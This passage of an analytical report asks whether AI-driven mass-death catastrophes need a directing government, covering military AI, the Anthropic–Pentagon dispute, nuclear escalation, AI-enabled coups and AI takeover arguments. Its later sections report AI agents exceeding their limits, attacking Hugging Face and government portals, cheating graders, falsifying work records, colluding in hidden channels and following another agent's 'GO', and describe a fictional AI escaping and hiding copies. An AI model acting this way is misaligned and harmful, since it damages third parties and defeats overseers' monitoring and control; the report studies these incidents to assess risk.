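Several governments in the twentieth century used their armies and police to kill a million or more people without AI. AI adds to the danger if it makes leaders more likely to start killing on that scale, or leaves fewer people able to stop them. Governments already use AI in war and surveillance, but the arguments that this could lead to a catastrophe are much more speculative.

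### AI in current wars

The US Department of Defense began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Israel's army has used AI to help select targets in Gaza.

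Amodei describes weapons now used in Ukraine as partially autonomous. He defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks its targets with no person involved. Drones that attacked retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020 may have done this, but it is hard to establish afterwards whether somebody was controlling a drone.

Deaths in these wars can't simply be attributed to AI. When software suggests a building as a target, officers still decide how certain the identification has to be, how many bystanders they are prepared to kill, and whether to strike. Governments also decided to fight the wars. UCDP records which side killed people, not whether an algorithm helped pick the target. To estimate how many deaths AI added, we would need to know how many people the same army would have killed without it, which nobody can observe.

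Military AI may reduce civilian deaths per strike but increase the total. Its defenders argue that better information should save civilians, because an army that knows exactly where its enemy is has less reason to flatten a whole street. But AI may also find targets faster than human analysts could, and so increase the number of strikes. If it cut civilian deaths per strike by 30% and doubled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 40%. Weapons that put no soldiers at risk may also make leaders more willing to go to war.

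Precise targeting protects civilians only if the army wants to spare them. In the Rwandan genocide the killers were looking for civilians, and better information about where people were hiding would have helped them find more. So precision offers little reassurance about a catastrophe, even if it makes ordinary air strikes less deadly.

Governments also use AI for spying. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a state-sponsored espionage campaign it called GTG-1002, and Amodei says in his statement that the company has shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. Espionage doesn't itself kill people, but a government that gains access to a computer system can also damage it. The known harm from such attacks is still small by the standards of war. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, but only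 for several hours.

Anthropic could act against these attackers because it monitors the commercial version of Claude. It has no such control over how its own government uses the version it supplies for national security work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That version, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the public one. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as a term in a contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce the prohibition technically or see directly how the department used the model. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, which both sides agreed on, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

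In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Amodei wrote that today's models are not reliable enough, offered to help improve them, and accepted that such weapons might eventually become critical to national defence.

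He argued that surveillance law has not kept up with the technology. The US government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out mass surveillance.

According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use of AI that Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a say in how it used AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never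 hold a veto over the department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

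Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth went on to designate the company under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed:

- **California, August 2026.** Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.
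- **Washington, September 2026.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

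On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

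These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, whatever the full court decides. Neither court was asked to stop the government from building autonomous weapons or watching its citizens. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, accepted that the department could choose another vendor. If Hegseth was right that the other vendors have no objections, one company's refusal only delays these uses.

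There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's position too. Katsas raised the possibility that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. A company such as Anthropic, which nobody elected, would hold a good deal of power over an elected government if it could switch off an army's software. Amodei agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But if companies shouldn't limit what governments do with AI, legislatures and courts have to, and so far they have left these two uses largely to the government's own judgement.

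### Escalation between nuclear powers

Nuclear war is the most obvious way for governments to kill millions of people quickly. On 26 September 1983, a technical fault caused a Soviet early-warning system to report that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles.

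We can't be sure that Petrov prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he applied common sense that nobody had built into the system, and he was free to act on it. A government that gave AI the power to retaliate would lose that protection. In 2024 the United States and China both endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least suggests that neither wants to give AI that power.

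A person who formally makes a decision may still depend heavily on AI. If software has sorted the radar data, estimated the chance of an attack and recommended a response, a leader with ten minutes to decide has little basis for overruling it. Keeping a human in control helps only if that person has enough time and independent information to disagree.

Automation elsewhere in the armed forces could also start a war that becomes nuclear. A leak in 2014 revealed that the US National Security Agency had a programme called MonsterMind, which was supposed to block cyberattacks and strike back automatically. If two rivals had such systems, a false alarm on one side could trigger a real attack, which the other side's system would answer. The systems could exchange several rounds of attacks before anyone understood how the conflict began, much as trading algorithms reacted to one another in the flash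 crash of 2010, but a missile strike could not be cancelled afterwards as trades could.

Rivalry makes this kind of automation hard to resist. A general may think that automating a response creates a 10% risk of disaster, but that not automating means almost certain defeat by a rival who has. Accepting the 10% risk then looks sensible to each side, although both would be safer if neither automated.

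A state would still direct most nuclear wars that began this way, because a leader would order the launch even if AI supplied the false warning. Fully automatic retaliation is harder to classify. A government that builds such a system has in effect ordered the launch in advance, so it seems fair to say that it directed the deaths, although it meant to retaliate for an attack that in this case never happened.

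AI might also undermine deterrence. Deterrence works because each side knows that the other could still retaliate after being hit, mainly with missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that advanced AI could locate both, or help to build a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack while it still could, which is the kind of danger Bostrom calls type 2a.

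In his January essay, Amodei adds that AI could run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a country might take over others with surveillance and propaganda alone, in which case there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response seemed justified.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can deter each other from seeking this kind of dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to building AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. They argue that the AI superpowers are already in this situation, because data centres are relatively easy to attack. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to say clearly in advance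 how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, which could bring about the catastrophe the arrangement is meant to prevent. Each government would also have to judge how close its rival was to dominance. Software progress is much harder to observe than the construction of missile silos, so a government could easily attack out of mistaken fear or wait too long.

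Deterrence may hold anyway. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is decent evidence that leaders are reluctant to use them. But if the yearly chance of nuclear war had been a constant 3.6%, we would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through those 81 years without one, so the record can't rule out a risk that high. Submarines were also very hard to find during that period, so the record is poor evidence of what leaders would do if AI put their ability to retaliate in doubt.

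### Repression that needs fewer people

Governments have killed many people within their own borders. Amodei argues that repression by today's autocracies is limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse orders they find too inhumane. An autocracy that relied on AI, he argues, would not have this limit.

China's government has already used AI surveillance to help repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and it exports surveillance technology to other autocratic states. The best-documented harm to the Uyghurs is mass detention, not killing on the scale of a catastrophe.

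To kill a large group of people, a government has to identify them, find them, and send someone to kill them or take them away. Today's AI can help with identifying and finding people. Amodei expects that a much more powerful system could read and understand the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. The government would still need people to kill them or take them away, but he imagines that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones could eventually do this instead, following every citizen and suppressing dissent without any soldiers. Nothing close to such a swarm exists, and building one would take a huge industrial effort, even with AI to design the drones.

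It is hard to say how much the need for human helpers has protected people in the past. Rummel's totals suggest that governments have usually found enough people who were willing, or too frightened to refuse. But death counts are biased evidence, because they leave out massacres that didn't happen because soldiers refused to carry them out. We can learn from them that this check has often failed, but very little about how often it has worked.

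Better surveillance might reduce direct killing, because a government that can find its opponents early can imprison a few of them, while a less informed one might shoot crowds. The greater danger may be that nobody can remove such a government. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A ruler with no reason to fear a revolt or his own colleagues could prolong a policy as deadly as the one behind Mao's famine.

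Amodei thinks this could happen even if no single country dominates the world. Several powers with strong AI might be unable to defeat one another, and so be deterred from attacking, while their populations, who have no comparable AI, would still be unable to resist their own governments.

### When a small group takes over a state

Attempts to seize power have also failed because people refused to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take control of the country. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

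Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of many other people, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The leaders of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the armed forces later adopt. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, weapons development and hacking to overpower everyone else.

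A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the size of the group matters. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each has a 90% chance of obeying, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If AI takes over most of the commanders' work and the plotters need only three people, the chance is 73%. The calculation exaggerates the protection that needing 20 commanders provides, because plotters choose people they trust and can often replace those who refuse. But it explains why Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is having too few "fingers on the button".

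Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come next, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, which their governments could seize. AI companies come last. They have computing power, expertise and contact with huge numbers of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

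He runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and the ranking suits its interests. It sells AI to the US government, and the ban on chip exports to China that he recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. He could still be right about the ranking. To his credit, he includes his own industry in it and says AI companies should be watched carefully.

If a company's leaders seized a state, it would be hard to say whether a government had caused the deaths that followed, because the leaders would be non-state actors while they planned the coup and state actors once they ruled. Deaths during the coup could be classed either way, as with rebels who later take power. A massacre by the new regime would fit the claim that a catastrophe requires a government, because a state would have directed it. But people who watched only existing governments would have missed the danger. A president who used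 AI to overthrow his own country's constitution would be a simpler case, since he was a state actor all along.

A successful coup isn't a catastrophe in itself. Most past coups killed few people, and a group with overwhelming AI might meet little resistance. Mass death would require a further step, such as a civil war, a purge, or a ruler who didn't care whether the population lived. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a reasonable case that AI would make coups easier, but we can't infer from that how many people the new rulers would kill.

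Amodei accepts that democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own people. He worries that these safeguards depend on such operations needing many people, any of whom might object, leak or resign. He also thinks some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode. He believes the US government could probably record public conversations on a massive scale without violating the Constitution. This legal gap hardly mattered until recently, because nobody could have sorted through that many recordings.

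The Anthropic dispute gives this reply some support. A company refused a demand from the armed forces, and a judge ruled that the government had punished it illegally. Many governments would not have allowed the refusal or the ruling. But the ruling came six months after the government acted, and an attempt to seize power could be over in days. Amodei suggests that military AI may need more direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. But when the appeals judges refused in April to suspend the designation, they said they did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Courts that defer to the executive in wartime will be least useful as a check during wars, when armies rely most on AI.

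## AI systems acting without a government's direction

During 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several companies and at least one government, without orders from any state. These intrusions are the best evidence so far of what AI systems do without a government's direction, though all were far smaller than a catastrophe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began an internal test of how well its AI agents could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own puzzle. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*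 (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

OpenAI's agents attacked another company, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had told them to attack test software, and was running them without some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

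The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Many had puzzles that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the grader to check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. (What the agents "expected" is an inference from the reasoning text that the models wrote while they worked.)

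According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and copied some private test data to a public page. They then gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

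METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. METR didn't investigate the takeover of OpenAI's computers, so the evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

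### Other intrusions

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. In the worst intrusion, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

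The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then decided it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an experimental model, stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its conclusion fits the facts, since the models were trying to do roughly what it had asked.

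Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But at that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 intrusions, and companies are running more and more agents.

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while looking for figures on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that it kept looking for another way in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The agent accessed unpublished statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks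 Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without that email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

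In October, a company called Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test, and some posed as Epoch employees to ask for data. Trajectory Labs, which suspended the tests on 2 November, said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this (Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*). People bear more of the blame here than in the other cases, because they had ordered the agents not to stop.

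It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), but a notice may describe anything from a serious break-in to a minor probe. METR's list of 44 incidents from several developers includes cases in which agents only faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Both counts depend on what companies look for and choose to disclose.

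### Deaths and loss of control

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported any deaths from these intrusions. The deaths that families have blamed on AI in court involve conversations with chatbots. In October, for example, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication (Sen, *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*). The allegations are unproven, and the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death (IBTimes UK, *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*). If true, the allegations are a better precedent for diffuse harm than for an AI takeover.

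People have also blamed AI agents for failures they probably didn't cause. In November the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might have caused failures at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. Investigators found no evidence of malicious AI and traced several of the failures to ordinary causes, such as a software bug and a router installation (IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*).

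The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control by the looser definitions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes a speech in which Stuart Russell called it "significant" loss of control, and reports that a United Nations scientific panel also defines the term without requiring the loss to be permanent. But OpenAI regained control, so the incident doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires no clear path to regaining it. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, it was a deviation, or at worst a mild case of bounded loss of control.

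In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that misbehaved in the same way could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack could kill people if hospitals and power stations failed for long enough, but Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill than biological attacks. An AI with a botnet would still need some way to affect the physical world to kill a million people.

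### The argument that an AI could kill everyone by itself

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without a government's direction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that has studied the danger for more than two decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing in its goals line by line, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Training for success on hard tasks tends to produce a system that pursues goals persistently, but they may not be the goals its developers intended. A system far more intelligent than people would then have reasons to get rid of us, since we might switch it off or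 build a rival, and we use land and energy that it could use for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would easily defeat us, and they conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

No step in this argument needs a government. A company could build the system, and the system would do the rest.

The July attack gives some support to the claim about training. OpenAI wanted agents that were good at finding weaknesses in software, but the agents it trained also worked hard at cheating. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the run and that training had rewarded them.

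The same attack also gives some reason for hope. OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls used for ordinary ChatGPT users. Some of the July agents refused to take part. One left after writing that others were gaining access to Hugging Face's servers, which it called "clearly unethical".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what it would do once nobody could correct it, because engineers can only test it while people still can. This is a reasonable worry about any system that can detect when people are testing it. It also makes their theory hard to refute, because good behaviour by today's models counts for little, and people will get only one chance to observe how a model behaves once they cannot correct it.

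*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a fictional model called Sable to show how an AI might defeat humanity. Sable escapes from the company that made it, raises money, runs hidden copies of itself, and gets people to do its physical work, many of whom don't know who they are working for. It still needs people to keep the power on, so it doesn't kill everyone at once. It arranges the release of a disease that leaves the world dependent on AI for medicine and labour. People then hand over more and more computers and robots to AI, until Sable no longer needs human help.

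They say that the details are only an illustration. Someone who plays chess against a far better player can't predict the moves but can predict the result. The comparison is helpful but limited, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while an escaped AI would start with very few resources. Even the best chess program loses to a beginner if it has only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces. How much this disadvantage would matter for an AI depends on how quickly it could get more resources.

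### How an AI might get what a state has

Governments that killed a million people had labour, money, materials, territory, and enough protection from interference to finish. An AI would need to acquire each of these or find a way to do without it.

**Labour** is the easiest to supply, as long as the work can be done on a computer. A copy of a model can start work immediately and needs no pay. During the July attack, one agent acted as an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from the organiser, directly or through other agents. But agents also got in one another's way, and some tried to stop the attack.

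Physical work is much harder because today's robots can't run a laboratory without people, so an AI would have to hire or deceive human workers. Many people do jobs for clients they have never met, and an AI could divide a project so that no worker saw its purpose. But Aum Shinrikyo's scientists failed even though they knew what they were trying to make and worked in the same buildings. Workers who didn't know the purpose would also be less able to notice mistakes, so dividing the project would make it harder to detect but less likely to succeed.

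There is very little evidence on how well an AI can obtain money. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed at all of them, and then found a way to manage without the number. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot with an account on the social network X, and cryptocurrency associated with the chatbot was later worth millions. Truth Terminal's human creator ran the project, so the AI did not act alone, but the case shows that some people will give money to an AI. An AI could also try to steal money if it had skills similar to those of the North Korean hackers who took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

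Money alone wouldn't be enough, however. Aum is said to have had about $1 billion.

An AI needs some materials that a terrorist group doesn't. The largest models run on expensive chips that use a lot of electricity, and the chips' owners can turn them off. The July agents got around this for a while by gaining control of some of OpenAI's computers. To make a weapon, an AI would need the same materials as anyone else, and intelligence alone wouldn't provide them. Montague's objection also applies, since an AI would have to run experiments to learn how a new organism spreads, and experiments take time and equipment.

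An AI could perhaps do without territory. Every rebel army that killed on a large scale needed land for its soldiers to live and train on, but software can run in many countries at once. A government that shuts down one copy may leave thousands running elsewhere. Those copies would still need somebody's hardware, however. A large model spread over ordinary hijacked computers would run slowly, because its parts have to exchange huge amounts of data. A model that stayed in data centres would be easier to find.

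**Protection from interference** may matter most, because an AI that could hide for long enough might solve the other problems gradually. The 2026 incidents give little reason to expect that people would detect it. Australia learned of the June intrusion only because OpenAI reported it nearly three months later. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. The July agents also tried to falsify records of their own work, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

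An AI would find it much harder to keep a project secret for a year than for a week. If people had a 5% chance of discovering the project each week, it would have about a 7% chance of lasting a year undetected. If the weekly chance were 1%, it would have a 59% chance. Better monitoring could therefore make a great difference even if it usually fails in any given week. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on that test.

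People also have to be able to act on a discovery. A company can shut down a test in minutes if it owns the computers. Removing an AI that ran half of a country's hospitals would be much harder, which is why people in Yudkowsky and Soares's story come to depend on Sable before it turns on them.

### The obstacles RAND found

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether AI could plausibly kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate.

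The researchers found that an AI would have great difficulty causing human extinction through nuclear war, disease or heating the Earth, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. Even an AI that could fire every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, some of them in isolated places, and the AI would have to find them. Heating the Earth until nobody could live on it would require making vast quantities of potent greenhouse gases, which people would have time to notice. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by disease or heating, but thought either would take a long and determined effort.

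On their account, an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to avoid detection by persuading or deceiving people, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the first of these, because they think a superintelligence could kill humanity as a side effect of using the planet for something else. They would also say that RAND examined only methods people already understand, and that a superintelligence would find others, though nobody can test that second claim. RAND's conclusion applies to an AI limited to known methods and doesn't address how likely an AI is to discover better ones.

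Most of these obstacles shrink or disappear if the threshold is a million deaths, which is one in 8,000 of the world's population. The AI would not have to track down survivors on remote islands or run its own power stations, since billions of people would still be alive to run them. A single nuclear strike on a large city could be enough. The AI would still need some of the things on RAND's list, namely an intention or willingness to kill, control over something physical, and the ability to deceive people for long enough. RAND's study is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI could not easily cause extinction by known means, but weak evidence that it could not cause a catastrophe.

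### Harm that nobody intends

In the other route, no single AI has to defeat humanity. Critch and Russell classify large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, so readers can see where governments are involved.

| Type of risk | Who is accountable | Would a government have directed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody in particular, because the systems of many creators interact | No |
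| Bigger than expected | Creators who did not expect a large effect on society | No, though a government creator would have enabled it |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large effect and thought it would be good | No, though a government creator would have enabled it |
| Wilful indifference | Creators who knew of a harmful side effect and carried on | Only if the creator was a government |
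| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals | No |
| State weaponisation | A government | Yes |

The last column applies this report's definitions and is not part of the taxonomy. The July attack would count as bigger than expected, because OpenAI thought the test would affect nothing outside its own laboratory. The table can't show which type is most likely, so governments could be the main danger even though they direct the harm in only one or two of the six rows.

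*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the first row into a general theory. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its population badly enough loses revenue and risks a strike or a mutiny.

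If AI does most of the work, this second kind of influence disappears. Personal income taxes and social security contributions provide roughly half of tax revenue in the average rich country. A government that raised this money from AI companies instead would depend much less on whether its people were healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that get their revenue from oil, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

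Competition keeps the process going, as in Critch and Russell's story, but here countries compete as well as companies. Trouble in one institution also spreads to the others. Rich AI companies can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment can make those laws popular. No one ever decides that people should lose control, but Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and might end in extinction.

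One objection is that people could protect themselves if each had an AI assistant that faithfully pursued their interests, warned them about what was happening and helped them organise. This would help, but it wouldn't remove the competition. Many drivers would have preferred air without lead, but each still had a reason to buy the cheaper leaded petrol. Governments had to ban it, and this theory predicts that governments would also become less responsive.

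A second objection is that people could own the machines and live on the profits. Many people own almost nothing, though, and the rest depend on the government to protect their property. Governments do support millions of people who can't work, such as pensioners and disabled people, which suggests they are less mercenary than the theory implies. But pensioners can vote, and they have children who pay taxes. No country has yet had to decide how to treat its people when hardly any of them contribute to the economy.

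The oil comparison also gives mixed evidence. Norway is rich in oil and has one of the world's most generous welfare states, but in Equatorial Guinea most people remained poor while the oil money went to the ruling family and its friends. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so good institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives. If the same is true of AI, gradual disempowerment would be a serious danger in some countries and not in others.

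The weakest step in the theory is the last one, from people losing power to people dying in large numbers. People can survive without power, as more than a billion cattle do without any political influence. For a million people to die, some institution has to stop providing food, water or medicine, or destroy the conditions people need to live. In Critch and Russell's scenario, automated companies do this by using up farmland and drinking water. This could happen, but a food shortage is hard to overlook, and governments would have years to act. The theory holds only if they are unable or unwilling to do so.

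### Whether these routes still go through governments

Many of the ways in which an AI could kill a million people make use of a government after all.

An AI could deceive a government. States have nuclear weapons and armies, so an AI that wanted to cause mass death quickly might find it easier to start a war than to build its own weapons. It could fake evidence of an attack, as a terrorist group might. It could also deceive a government's own AI systems, which may be easier to fool than officials. In July, one agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An army that relied on similar agents would run the risk that they would follow false orders from other AI systems.

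If an AI deceived a government into launching missiles, the government would still count as directing the killing. The claim that a catastrophe requires a directing state would still hold, but only by definition. Better leaders or a less aggressive foreign policy might not have prevented the war, because the decisive choice was the AI's decision to deceive the government.

A government could adopt the AI that later causes the harm. RAND thinks an AI would need control over important physical systems, and the simplest way to get that control is for the systems' owners to hand it over. Rivalry already gives armed forces reasons to hand over control before the AI is trustworthy. If an AI system controlling weapons began to kill people without an order, the government would be an enabling state, unless it had knowingly permitted the system to do so.

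An AI could also take over a government's decisions while the government formally remained in place. Ministers might keep signing documents that AI systems had written and nobody had time to read. International law would probably still attribute the results to the state, but the government would not have directed any harm in the sense used here, because nobody in it would have knowingly chosen that harm.

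A catastrophe could happen with almost no government involvement in two ways. An AI could arrange for people to make and release a disease, if it overcame the practical problems that defeated Aum, or many companies could together ruin something that people need to live. In both cases, a government would at most have enabled the harm or failed to prevent it. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and armies would not prevent either catastrophe, though it would remove some of the easiest ways for an AI or a reckless leader to cause one.

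## How laws, treaties and company frameworks treat governments

A rule that kept AI away from nuclear weapons and armies would have to bind governments. Most existing rules on catastrophic AI risk bind companies, and the companies wrote some of the most detailed ones themselves. Governments appear in these rules more often as possible thieves of an AI model than as users who might kill people with it. Older treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons bind governments, with mixed results.

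### Whom the companies guard against

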